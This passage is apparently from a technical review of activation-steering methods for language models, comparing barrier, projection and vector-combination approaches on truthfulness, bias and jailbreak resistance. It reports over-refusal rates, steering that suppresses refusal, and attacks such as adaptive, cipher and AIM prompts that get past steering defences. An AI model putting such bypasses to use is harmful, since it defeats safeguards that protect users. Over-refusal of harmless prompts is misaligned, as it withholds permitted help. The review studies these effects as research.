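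The quadratic program with linear probes is the closest published method to projecting onto an intersection of separately trained half-spaces, although its constraints limit the change between tokens instead of the activation itself. It reduced the harmful rate by 61%. Neural barriers did better under every rule, which suggests that the flat boundaries missed something, but a network with nearly 4,000 times as many weights has other advantages too. In Chen and colleagues' setup, however, a neural classifier steered worse than their polytope. The two groups used different rules to compute the edit, so neither result settles how much the shape of the boundary matters.

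### Steering strength and its cost

The main attack tests used HarmBench, with four barriers trained together from a single "safe" or "unsafe" label, much as in SaP. These tests measure how well curved constraints work, but not whether constraints for separate behaviors are compatible. The table shows how steering strength affected Qwen2-1.5B. The fixed attacks are the nine that supplied the training data. The adaptive attack searches for prompts that work against the steered model. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless prompts that the model refused.

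| Strength α | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.89% | 62.00% | 27.60% | 55.69% | 24.94% |
| 0.001 | 0.20% | 56.80% | 28.00% | 55.72% | 13.03% |
| 0.01 | 0.66% | 24.80% | 29.44% | 55.65% | 12.95% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 12.67% | 60.13% | 50.24% | 12.36% |
| 1 | 0.00% | 2.67% | 76.93% | 37.80% | 7.25% |

At a strength of 0.01, steering blocked most attacks with little effect on over-refusal or MMLU. Resisting the adaptive attack required stronger steering, and at 0.1 the over-refusal rate was already more than twice that of the unsteered model. The experiment with 14 barriers used a strength of 1. On HarmBench, that strength made the same model refuse about three quarters of harmless prompts.

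The best strength varies by model. Tran and colleagues say that their main results use 0.01, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral-8B and Llama2-7B match their results for 0.1. For Ministral, fixed attacks succeeded 8.57% of the time at 0.01, compared with 0.83% in the main results. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.2 increased over-refusal from 21% to 68% and reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 63% to 10%.

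BarrierSteer at its recommended strength cut Qwen2's accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 24.94% to 12.95%, contrary to the claim that it preserves general ability. The other three models lost less than two points in the main results. The barriers may not be the cause, because Qwen2's accuracy fell just as far at a tenth of that strength, and three other steering methods, including SaP, also scored between 12.4% and 13.2%. The shared steering code or test setup could explain the drop, but Tran and colleagues don't identify a cause.

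In another test on Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the learned barriers only to decide when to steer, then applied a fixed edit instead of computing one for each activation. Adding a steering vector reduced attack success from 19.50% to 18.17%, and removing a direction reduced it to 12.50%. BarrierSteer's own edits reduced it to zero, so most of the benefit comes from computing the edit for each activation.

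### How long each edit takes

With four barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, a merged edit took 2.40 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 33.77 for the full quadratic program and 190.67 for SaP's search. Generating complete answers to a set of direct harmful requests took 35.3 seconds without steering, 39.4 with merged barriers and 102.1 with SaP.

Exact projection can be faster than these timings suggest. About 28 of the 33.77 milliseconds went to solving a program with only four constraints. The method that keeps two barriers spent about 26 milliseconds on the same stage, although its closed form needs only a few operations once the gradients are known. Hou and colleagues solved a program with eight fixed linear constraints in under half a millisecond. With curved barriers, solutions can't be stored in advance because the gradients change at every token, but the problem can still be reduced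 to one unknown per barrier (Section 2).

Merging has a larger speed advantage when there are many barriers. In a test with 60 smaller networks, the merged edit took 8.84 milliseconds and the quadratic program took 274.77, of which 242 were spent computing gradients. Part of this gap is also avoidable, because the networks are independent and better code could compute their gradients together.

### Why SaP did worse in the rerun

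Tran and colleagues retrained SaP for comparison and found much weaker protection than Chen and colleagues had reported. The averages in Section 6 aren't directly comparable with the rerun's average, because they include a test based on JailbreakBench that the rerun's average leaves out. So the table gives average attack success rates on HarmBench alone.

| Model | SaP, Chen and colleagues | SaP, rerun | BarrierSteer |
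|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | about 0.05% | 6.88% | 1.28% |
| Ministral-8B | about 1.7% | 23.91% | 0.83% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | about 0.8% | 5.35% | 0.66% |

The rerun was weaker on all three models, including Qwen2, whose higher average in Section 6 comes from the JailbreakBench test.

The results differ partly because the two groups split their data differently. Chen and colleagues trained on 80% of the attack prompts from the three strongest attacks, so the same harmful request could appear in both training and testing with different wording. Tran and colleagues trained on 320 harmful requests and tested on 80 others. Their test is stricter and closer to real use, where people make requests that aren't in the training data. Under this split, SaP gave Llama2 no more protection than the unsteered model already had, with attacks on the unsteered model succeeding only 6.06% of the time.

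The settings also differed. For Qwen2, Chen and colleagues gave the term that rewards moving deeper into the safe region 500 times the weight of the penalty for violations. In the rerun, that term had one twenty-thousandth of the penalty's weight for every model. Tran and colleagues argue that tuning does not explain SaP's weakness, because changing the violation penalty on Gemma left attack success between 8.0% and 8.5%. However, they did not vary the reward term or repeat the check on the three models above. The rerun is good evidence that SaP generalizes less well than its original results suggest, but the gap between SaP and BarrierSteer may partly reflect tuning.

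### The missing direct test

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to run alternating projections or Dykstra's algorithm over separate regions for truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. The closest papers cover only part of this. *ODESteer* (Zhao et al., 2026) steers with a barrier function and reports gains of 5.7% on TruthfulQA, 2.5% on UltraFeedback and 2.4% on RealToxicityPrompts. These benchmarks roughly correspond to the three behaviors, but gains on separate benchmarks don't show that one edit can satisfy all three constraints. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* uses only one barrier, against hallucination.

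*Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) runs a parallel version of Dykstra's algorithm inside neural networks that process data arranged as nodes and links. Computation is therefore unlikely to have prevented a test on language models.

Adding a helpfulness constraint, trained on harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, would make the experiment with 14 barriers a test of conflicting constraints, because a refusal would no longer satisfy all of them. The cosines between the barrier gradients would measure how strongly the constraints oppose each other at each token. Comparing both the harmful rate and over-refusal under the exact and merged edits would show whether the exact edit handles this conflict better.

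## Experiments that combine steering vectors instead of regions

Most attempts to steer a model toward several behaviors at once use steering vectors rather than regions. The more successful ones already do part of what a projection does, by correcting for the overlap between directions or adjusting the edit to the activation. Most of these have no threshold at which the edit stops, and none of their tests shows whether the lack of one matters when steering several behaviors at once.

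### When plain addition breaks a model

In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) steered a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with three vectors at once, for empathy, accountability and minimalism. The vectors pointed in similar directions, with pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87. Adding all three at 12 consecutive layers with a strength of 0.3 raised perplexity from 15 to about 80,000.

Deng attributes the collapse to two independent sources and measured each at a strength of 0.5:

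- **Growing norms.** The additions accumulated from layer to layer until the activations were up to 3.4 times their normal length. The probability of the model's favorite next token fell from 43% to 11%.
- **Non-orthogonal directions.** When Deng added one vector alone, the last layer's activation had a cosine of about 0.65 with it. With all three, the cosines fell to between 0.38 and 0.43.

The second measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. If three vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87, their sum has a cosine of 0.91 to 0.96 with each of them, so addition alone would barely lower the alignment. Most of the drop must come from how later layers processed a badly distorted activation, so the second measurement may reflect the first problem again.

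Deng's method, GEMS, makes the vectors perpendicular before combining them, keeps the length of the edited vector fixed, and edits only each layer's attention output. It also weakens the edits toward the first and last of the 12 layers. The table shows accuracy on 50 GSM8K math problems and perplexity on ordinary text.

| Version | Math accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 92% | 14.8 |
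| GEMS | 98% | 15.2 |
| GEMS without perpendicular vectors | 92% | 15.5 |
| GEMS applied to the whole layer's output | 4% | not reported |
| Plain addition | 4% | 25,173 |

Making the vectors perpendicular did little to prevent the collapse, since the version without it worked almost as well. The table doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the norms either, because no version drops only that constraint. The version that edited the whole layer's output kept the norms fixed and still collapsed.

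Making the vectors perpendicular helped keep the three behaviors distinct. Deng set their strengths in the ratio 3:2:1. Two layers after the last edit, the steered activations had moved by 0.72, 0.41 and 0.30 along three perpendicular axes built from the vectors. Without the correction, the shifts were 1.31, 0.29 and 0.27, so most of the edit was along the first axis. However, the correction removes from each vector whatever it shares with the earlier ones. If every pair of original vectors has a cosine of 0.8, GEMS's third direction has a cosine of only 0.54 with the original third vector. The order of the vectors determines which behavior's vector changes most.

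### When plain addition works

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, argue that plain addition is reliable if each vector gets its own layer and strength. In one test, they steered four models, with 8 to 70 billion weights, to answer English questions briefly and in another language. They first tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. The language vector worked best early in the network and the conciseness vector nearer the middle, so in Llama-3.1-8B they added the first at layer 6 and the second at layer 14.

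Choosing the layer and strength made adding this pair of vectors work for many languages. But the average score, which combined success on language, brevity and relevance, was generally lower than that of a prompt asking for a brief answer in the target language. Results varied widely between languages. Kang and colleagues suspect the cause is a slight overlap between the two vectors at late layers, although they added both vectors in the first half of every network.

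These results don't contradict Deng's, because Kang and colleagues used nearly perpendicular vectors and edited one layer for each vector, while Deng used overlapping vectors and edited 12 layers. Applying overlapping vectors at separate layers doesn't seem to make them work together, as an experiment below on climate questions shows.

Vectors can even reinforce each other if their goals are compatible. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) fitted one vector for each of three chess tactics, using 40 puzzles per tactic, and added them to a network that predicts human moves. One vector alone raised the log-probability of the correct move by 0.40 on average, and all three together raised it by 0.80. However, the combined edit was also larger, and all three vectors served the same goal of finding the best move. Like the 14 harm categories in the last section, this experiment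 barely tests what happens when goals conflict.

### Correcting for overlap

If the vectors overlap, the formula that Section 4 used to make every probe score equal its threshold can also cancel the cross-effects. If r lists the change in score that the engineer wants along each direction and G is the Gram matrix, the strengths are

λ = G⁻¹r

This gives the shortest edit that changes every score by exactly the requested amount.

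In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on questions about climate policy. They steered Llama-3.2-3B toward one of four values at a time: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. A second language model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and judged which emphasized each value more. The table shows how often the second model chose the steered answer, so 50% means no change.

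| Method | Target value | Other three values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vectors, plain addition | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Mean-difference vectors, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |
| Probe directions, uncorrected | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 points |
| One layer per value | 50.6% | 49.1% | 1.5 points |

The correction more than doubled the difference, but mostly by reducing emphasis on the other values. Because the corrected edit leaves the other three scores unchanged, the geometry predicts that the judge would choose the steered answer about half the time on those values. As in earlier sections, the edit set the scores exactly but did not control the text as precisely.

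With eight or ten values at once, plain addition raised the other values more than the target, while corrected steering still raised the target more than the others, by 9.0 points with eight values and 6.7 with ten. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the correction increased this difference for mean-difference vectors only from 1.0 to 3.4 points. Asking the 3B model to emphasize the target value gave a difference of 16.9 points, which was not a statistically significant advantage over corrected steering. Doing both gave 27.7 points.

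Pan and colleagues found that probe directions and mean-difference vectors for the same value are nearly perpendicular, and they conclude that probes detect a value but can't steer toward it. Their results don't support the claim about steering, because the probe directions in the table steered about as well as the uncorrected vectors. This matters for region methods, which move activations along probe weights.

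Another difference from projection is that the correction cancels increases in the other scores. Suppose four directions all have cosines of 0.8 with each other and the engineer wants to raise one score by 1. A one-unit edit does this but also raises the other three by 0.8 each. The corrected edit keeps those three fixed, but it has to be 1.96 units long. Projection onto half-spaces would give the one-unit edit, since a half-space sets no upper limit on a score. The longer edit makes sense when the values compete, but there is no reason to cancel the side effect when an edit improves both truthfulness and harmlessness.

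### Setting a score instead of adding to it

A fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it starts. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, instead set the activation's position along the steering direction. If u is a steering vector of length one and t is the target score, the edit is

x′ = x + (t − u·x)u

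This is the one-probe projection from Section 2, except that it also applies when the score is already above the target. The region is the flat set where the score equals t.

Setting two traits one after the other is therefore one round of alternating projections, so only the trait set last is sure to end up at its intended setting (Section 3). Ogasawara and colleagues measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the setting for another, correlated trait in Llama 2 7B. One such pair was seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems, whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.87. Averaged over the correlated pairs, the variation was 0.36 when they set the measured trait last, 0.98 when they set it first, and 1.51 with plain addition.

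To remove the dependence on order, they change coordinates. The part of the activation that lies in the span of the steering vectors has a unique form

z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + zₖuₖ

as long as the vectors are linearly independent. The method sets the numbers z₁, …, zₖ directly and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Changing one of them doesn't change the others, so the order no longer matters.

But making the coordinates independent doesn't make the scores independent. Raising the coordinate for power by 1 moves the activation along the power vector, which also raises the activation's score on the coordination vector by 0.87. This may explain why the variation was 0.83 with the new coordinates, well above the 0.36 for a trait set last. Computing the edit from the Gram matrix, as Pan and colleagues do, would set all the scores at once, so no trait would have to come first.

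The comparison on three standard tests also suggests that setting the score matters more than changing coordinates. TruthfulQA measures resistance to common misconceptions, Toxigen measures toxicity, and BBQ measures social bias. Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for all three. Higher percentages are better on each test.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
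| No steering | 63.0% | 89.0% | 59.5% |
| Plain addition | 54.0% | 81.0% | 59.0% |
| Setting each score in turn | 84.0% | 96.0% | 72.0% |
| Setting all the new coordinates | 78.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |

Plain addition made all three results worse, even after the researchers tuned the range of strengths for each vector. Both methods that adapt the edit to the activation improved all three. This is good evidence for computing the edit separately for each activation, as projection does, but not for using half-spaces in particular.

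### Learned gates and subspaces

#### MAT-Steer

MAT-Steer, by Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, learns both the steering vectors and when to use them. For behaviors 1 to k it computes

x′ = x + Σ σ(aᵢ·x + cᵢ)θᵢ

and then rescales x′ to the length of x. Each θᵢ is a steering vector. The sigmoid σ turns the linear score aᵢ·x + cᵢ into a gate between 0 and 1, so every behavior has something like a probe that decides how strongly to steer each token.

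Training compares whole distributions, not only averages, to make edited activations from bad examples resemble activations from good ones. Additional penalties push the gates toward zero on good examples, keep most gates nearly closed on bad ones, and make the vectors perpendicular. In tests that removed one component at a time, the penalty that keeps most gates nearly closed on bad examples made the largest difference.

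The gate resembles a soft half-space, but it doesn't measure how far the activation has to move. Before rescaling, behavior i can contribute at most one full θᵢ, however large the shortfall. The gate's value also never reaches zero, so an activation that already satisfies the constraint is still moved slightly.

On Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on TruthfulQA, from 48.1% to 57.6% on Toxigen and from 51.8% to 60.3% on BBQ. It outperformed nine alternatives, including fine-tuning, on all three. GPT-4 also scored open-ended answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and MAT-Steer won 56% of comparisons with the best other steering method.

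Later tests make it hard to say how large the benefit is. Ogasawara and colleagues could not reproduce the original data split, and their unsteered model already scored 89% on Toxigen. They used the instruction-tuned version of the model, so their scores are not comparable with the original ones.

#### MSRS

In *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also retrained MAT-Steer, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.0 points, compared with 12.0 in the original tests. ITI, an older method that adds vectors to selected attention heads, raised the score by 8.7 points in the new tests and 2.8 in the original ones. The ranking of the two methods is therefore reversed between the studies, perhaps because the models and tuning differed.

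Their own method, MSRS, gives each behavior a separate group of perpendicular directions, plus one group that all behaviors share. It finds the shared group from the behaviors' average activations, then looks for each behavior's own directions in what remains. Complex behaviors get more directions than simple ones. The edit is

x′ = x + Rᵀ diag(m)(Wx + b − Rx)

where the rows of R are the directions, W and b are learned, and m contains a learned weight between 0 and 1 for each direction. If the directions are perpendicular and have length one, a weight of 1 replaces the activation's coordinate along that direction with a learned target. If W were zero and every weight were 1, this would be a projection onto the flat set where Rx = b. MSRS lets both the target and the weights depend on the activation, which is more flexible but gives the engineer no threshold to set.

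MSRS raised the TruthfulQA score from 45.6% to 56.3% and BBQ accuracy from 60.8% to 64.5%. Another pair of tests measured two competing goals, following ordinary instructions and refusing unsafe ones. MSRS raised the model's win rate on ordinary instructions from 12% to 36% and its refusal score on unsafe ones from 0.49 to 0.53. Adding worked examples to the prompt gave 27% and 0.52, so much of the improvement didn't require steering. Jiang and colleagues don't report over-refusal for this pair, but it is still closer to a test of helpfulness against harmlessness than the experiment with 14 barriers.

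### ORBIT and K-Steering

K-Steering trains one nonlinear classifier to recognize all the behaviors in an activation. To steer, it follows the gradient of the classifier's loss L, which is low when the wanted behaviors are present and the unwanted ones absent. Poupart and colleagues give the update as

x′ = x − α∇L(x)

BarrierSteer and K-Steering both follow the gradients of trained networks, but BarrierSteer uses the barrier's score to calculate how far to move, while K-Steering multiplies the gradient by a fixed strength. With a standard classification loss, K-Steering's gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes confident, so the edit shrinks too but never reaches zero.

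ORBIT requires no training beyond collecting contrasting examples. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, give each behavior a plane with two axes. The first is its mean-difference direction, and the second captures most of the remaining variation between the examples. At each token the method does the following:

1. It computes the activation's score along each behavior's first axis.
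2. If every score is zero or positive, it leaves the activation alone.
3. Otherwise, it adds up the first axes of the behaviors with negative scores, weighted by how negative they are.
4. It takes the part of the activation that lies in those behaviors' planes and turns it to point along that sum, without changing its length.
5. Optionally, it adds a further push toward the behaviors that had negative scores.

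The first two steps describe half-spaces with thresholds at zero. Unlike projection, the rotation doesn't stop at the boundary. It can turn an activation just below zero all the way to the target direction, but it leaves one at exactly zero unchanged.

Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with K-Steering and plain addition on five tones, such as concise and empathetic, and five traits, such as humor and deception. A language model scored each target behavior from 0 to 10. These are the averages when steering toward three behaviors at once.

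| Model and target | No steering | Plain addition | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tones | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tones | 5.16 | 5.74 | 4.88 | 5.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 1.92 | 3.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, traits | 1.79 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits | 1.86 | 2.21 | 1.85 | 3.83 |

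ORBIT did much better than plain addition on traits and about as well on tones. It also improved the target behaviors more evenly. On a measure that is positive only if every target behavior improves, ORBIT's average was above zero in all 18 settings, while plain addition's average was slightly below zero for three tones on all three models.

Two features of the comparison favor ORBIT. First, it edits every layer, whereas plain addition usually works at only a few, and Ghasemi and colleagues think this explains much of the gain on traits. Second, K-Steering's scores on Qwen, including those for coherence, are almost identical to the unsteered model's, so the automatic search for the largest strength that kept the text coherent seems to have selected almost no steering. On a separate benchmark of helpfulness, Ghasemi and colleagues report that ORBIT also does better than MAT-Steer and MSRS.

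K-Steering also failed in a much simpler test by Poupart and colleagues. They trained a small network to cross a grid by either of two routes, then tried to make it prefer the upper one. K-Steering raised how often it took that route from 43% to 45%. At the fork, the network's activation is the same whichever route it is about to take, so labeling activations by route gives no information about the choice itself. There is a similar problem with regions learned from outcomes in language models. Just before an answer begins, the activation is the same whether the model then answers truthfully or falsely.

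### Conceptors, between vectors and regions

A conceptor is a matrix C that keeps some directions of an activation and weakens others. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, describe it as an ellipsoidal region, because it records how far a set of activations extends in each direction. Let σ be the average squared size of those activations along one of their main directions, and let a be a setting called the aperture. The conceptor multiplies the activation's component in that direction by

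γ = σ/(σ + a⁻²)

which is near 1 where the recorded activations are large and near 0 where they are small.

Conceptors can be combined with an AND operation:

C_A AND C_B = (C_A⁻¹ + C_B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

If A keeps 90% of a direction and B keeps 10%, their combination keeps 9.9%, so it keeps much of a direction only if both conceptors do. A NOT operation, I − C, keeps what C removes. On a set of tasks, Postmus and Abreu found that combining conceptors this way worked better than adding steering vectors.

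Combining conceptors with AND differs from intersecting regions. Two half-spaces with perpendicular directions always overlap and are easy to satisfy together, but two conceptors that keep perpendicular directions have nothing in common, so AND removes everything. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, therefore tested one pair of topics with little overlap and one with more. They gave Gemma-2-2B 300 multiple-choice questions per pair, each with one answer that reflected both topics.

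For political leaning and sentiment, whose main directions overlap by about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, AND raised the probability of that answer from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model didn't choose it more often. For abortion and LGBTQ rights, with an overlap of 0.50, the probability rose from 0.29 to 0.34. Combining AND with NOT was better at separating the second pair. It raised the probability of the answer about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. These figures come from the best settings for each method, so they may overstate what an engineer would get on new questions.

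A conceptor scales down the components of an activation rather than projecting it onto the ellipsoid, although it is usually described as a "soft projection". Projecting an activation a second time changes nothing, but a conceptor with γ = 0.5 halves a component each time it is applied, even if the activation is already inside the ellipsoid. It also treats an activation and its opposite alike, so it can't require a score to be above a threshold. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues add to this limitation by training each conceptor on both poles of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment. Their conceptors therefore make a model express more sentiment, not specifically positive sentiment. A truthfulness conceptor trained this way would also keep the directions typical of false statements.

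Their conceptors were not very soft either. Each came from 200 sentences, so it could keep at most 200 directions. On Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, the values of γ summed to between 196 and 198. The conceptors therefore kept nearly everything in the span of their training sentences and removed the rest.

In open-ended text, mixing the original activation with the conceptor-filtered one produced degenerate output in 13% of settings. Replacing the activation with the filtered one steered more strongly but produced degenerate output in 38%. Two kinds of added vector did so in 30% and 58%. Both vectors averaged over the two poles, unlike an ordinary steering vector, so this comparison doesn't show that conceptors are better than the vectors in the rest of this section.

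### What a threshold would add

In a small example comparing the methods, behaviors A and B have directions with a cosine of −0.6 and thresholds of 0. The activation scores −1 on A, which is too low, and 0.5 on B, which is acceptable.

| Method | Length of edit | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Plain addition, strength 1 for each | 0.89 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Corrected for overlap, raising each score by 1 | 2.24 | 0 | 1.5 |
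| ORBIT at one layer, without the extra push | 2 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Projection | 1.01 | 0 | 0 |

The ORBIT row assumes that A's second axis has no effect. ORBIT overshoots on A and pushes B below its threshold, though it could correct B at the next layer. The corrected vectors avoid interference but also raise B's already acceptable score, more than doubling the size of the edit. An engineer could request a change in A alone, but the next token may need a different change.

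Setting both scores to 0 would give the same result as projection here. If B had started at 2, though, setting both scores to 0 would require an edit of 2.02 units, while projection would move the activation one unit and leave B at 1.4. Making vectors perpendicular, or correcting for their overlap, removes cross-effects along the chosen directions, but only a threshold determines how far the edit should go.

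The existing comparisons show whether stopping improves the text, but only for single behaviors. Hou and colleagues' projection shortened reasoning with better accuracy than a steering vector, and BarrierSteer's computed edits blocked more attacks than fixed ones. For several behaviors, no experiment compares the two approaches. The tests of MAT-Steer, MSRS, ORBIT, GEMS, the corrected vectors and the conceptors include no method that projects into a learned region, and the experiment with 14 barriers compared only different ways of enforcing the barriers.

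A small change to Pan and colleagues' setup would fill this gap. Replacing the fixed request r with each activation's shortfalls and forbidding negative strengths would turn the correction into the quadratic program of Section 2. If both versions used the same directions, layer and average edit length, any difference in the generated text would come from the thresholds.

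## Measured side effects on truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness

Steering one behavior often changes others, and the size and direction of the change depend on the model and the method. Steering a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it refuse harmless ones too. Methods that steer only on some prompts or tokens reduce this problem, which suggests that the right region for harmlessness depends on the prompt.

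### Steering one behavior and testing the rest

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B toward one goal at a time and tested them on 18 datasets in nine areas. The goals were to reduce bias, to reduce hallucination (false or unsupported statements), and to suppress refusal, which makes a model easier to misuse. The other areas include:

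- social behaviors, such as sycophancy, which means agreeing uncritically with the user;
- normative judgment, which covers moral and political questions;
- epistemic integrity, which combines TruthfulQA with a test of whether the model distorts a text while rephrasing it.

The experiments compared five steering methods. CAA, PCA and LAT add a fixed vector to the model's activations, while DIM and ACE project the activations onto flat sets. DIM removes the activation's component along the steering direction, and ACE sets that component to its average in the contrasting examples. In the standard setup, a filter discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions.

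Siu and colleagues call the side effects entanglement. For n tests outside the steered area, they compute

entanglement = √((d₁² + … + dₙ²)/n)

where dᵢ is the change in the score on test i. Squaring gives large changes more weight. If one of ten tests changes by 30 points and the rest stay the same, the entanglement is 9.5 points, although the average change is only 3. The table shows results across the three models and five methods, in percentage points.

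| Steering goal | Social behaviors | Normative judgment | Epistemic integrity | Refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress refusal | 12.9 | 9.7 | 6.6 | (steered) | 0.9 |
| Reduce hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Reduce bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Some individual effects were much larger. Scores for social behaviors fell by as much as 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful and 343 were beneficial. The harmful changes were also larger, making up 84% of the total squared change.

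The first row probably understates the side effects of successful refusal steering, because it averages over all five methods and three of them hardly suppressed refusal in the standard setup. CAA, PCA and LAT had attack success rates of at most 7% on validation prompts, compared with 54% to 80% for DIM and ACE.

Truthfulness and harmlessness did not simply trade off. When steering suppressed refusal, 70% of the squared change in epistemic integrity was an improvement, though the combined figure doesn't show whether TruthfulQA or the rephrasing test improved. Steering against hallucination barely affected refusal on average, but in Llama, steering against answers that contradict the given context made the model comply with some harmful requests, even with a gate meant to limit steering to relevant prompts. This steering also made the model more biased and lowered its morality scores.

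### Which conflicts recur

In all three models, social behaviors and normative judgment changed most, reasoning changed little, and suppressing refusal increased sycophancy. Other effects differed between models. Suppressing refusal made Llama much more biased and severely lowered its morality scores, but had negligible effects on bias and morality scores in Qwen. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model.

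Side effects also depend on the steering method. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against unsupported claims, PCA also reduced contradictions of the given context, while CAA increased them. Their results only partly support their conclusion that smaller models are a useful guide to larger ones in the same family. DIM reduced hallucination in the Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights but increased it in the one with 3 billion.

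An engineer therefore can't copy a set of constraints from one model to another and expect the same conflicts. Calibrating thresholds for each model would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help when prompts need different thresholds within one model.

Removing the filter on next-token probabilities made steering more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. Replacing the filter with a gate from an earlier method, CAST, kept the effectiveness and, for refusal, brought entanglement back close to its level with the filter. The gate turns steering on only if the activation's cosine similarity with a reference vector is on the right side of a threshold.

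The gates recognized some kinds of prompt better than others. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect gate, ranged from 0.89 to 0.997 for refusal and from 0.70 to 0.95 for unsupported claims.

Gated steering did poorly on bias. Siu and colleagues explain that prompts about bias resemble ordinary instructions, so the gate turns steering on too often. This can't fully explain the Llama results, because its gates for implicit bias had F1 scores of at least 0.96. Perhaps those gates partly detect the multiple-choice format, which many of the unrelated tests also use but ordinary instructions don't.

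### Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones

Siu and colleagues did not steer models toward refusal because earlier work had found that this makes them refuse everything. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, try to avoid that outcome by making the edit depend on the activation:

x′ = x + λΔx

Here λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix. They choose Δ in two steps:

1. They find the directions in which activations from harmless prompts have almost no component, and let Δ read only those directions. Harmless activations then give Δx ≈ 0. Mathematicians call the set of vectors with no component along any of the harmless activations a null space.
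2. Among the matrices that satisfy this condition, they use regularized least squares to find one for which Δx is close to a fixed refusal vector r whenever x comes from a harmful prompt. This problem has a closed-form solution.

COAST limits the directions an edit can take, whereas AlphaSteer limits which activations receive one.

In two dimensions, suppose harmless activations lie along the first axis and harmful ones lie at (1, 1). The matrix then adds the refusal vector r multiplied by the activation's second coordinate. An activation at (5, 0) doesn't change, one at (1, 1) receives all of r, and one at (1, 0.5) receives half of it. An activation at (1, −1) moves away from refusal, because a linear rule has no threshold and a negative coordinate reverses the edit.

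Across many harmless prompts, the activations usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the directions with the least activity as the null space, so the edit on harmless prompts is small but not zero.

They tested seven kinds of attack on 100 harmful questions. The table gives average attack success rates.

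| Model | No steering | Refusal vector on every prompt | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 0% | 19% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 0% | 33% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75% | 1% | 27% | 2% |

Adding the refusal vector to every prompt stops nearly all attacks but also affects harmless prompts. AlphaSteer stops slightly fewer attacks. On Llama, most of the difference comes from one attack, which encodes the request in a cipher and still succeeded 37% of the time. Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer largely preserved performance on instructions, math and the safe questions in XSTest, which measure over-refusal.

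With CAST, an attack called AIM succeeded as often as it did without steering, 8% of the time on Llama and 75% on Qwen. The most likely explanation is that CAST's gate never turned steering on. The refusal vector in the second column stopped AIM every time.

*OPIUM* (2026) keeps a single steering vector for all prompts but modifies it to reduce two side effects. Vectors that make a model more useful can weaken its safety, and refusal vectors can cause over-refusal. The method uses two sets of prompts to optimize the new vector. On prompts where the original vector works well, the new one is trained to reproduce the activations that the original causes at a later layer, and on prompts where the original does damage, it is trained to match the activations of a safer reference model. This relies on the layers in between being nonlinear, because if they were linear, a fixed vector would cause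 the same change on every prompt.

*OPIUM* reports that its optimized vectors gave a better tradeoff between safety and usefulness than ordinary steering or removing a direction, for both side effects. But the optimization has to run again for every new vector, and it requires prompts that separate the wanted effect from the unwanted one. A vector that makes a model answer in another language is a difficult case. Safe refusals should be in that language too, but a reference model that refuses in English pulls the optimized vector back toward English. *OPIUM* leaves open whether several optimized vectors can work together without interfering, so it does not yet solve steering toward several behaviors at once.

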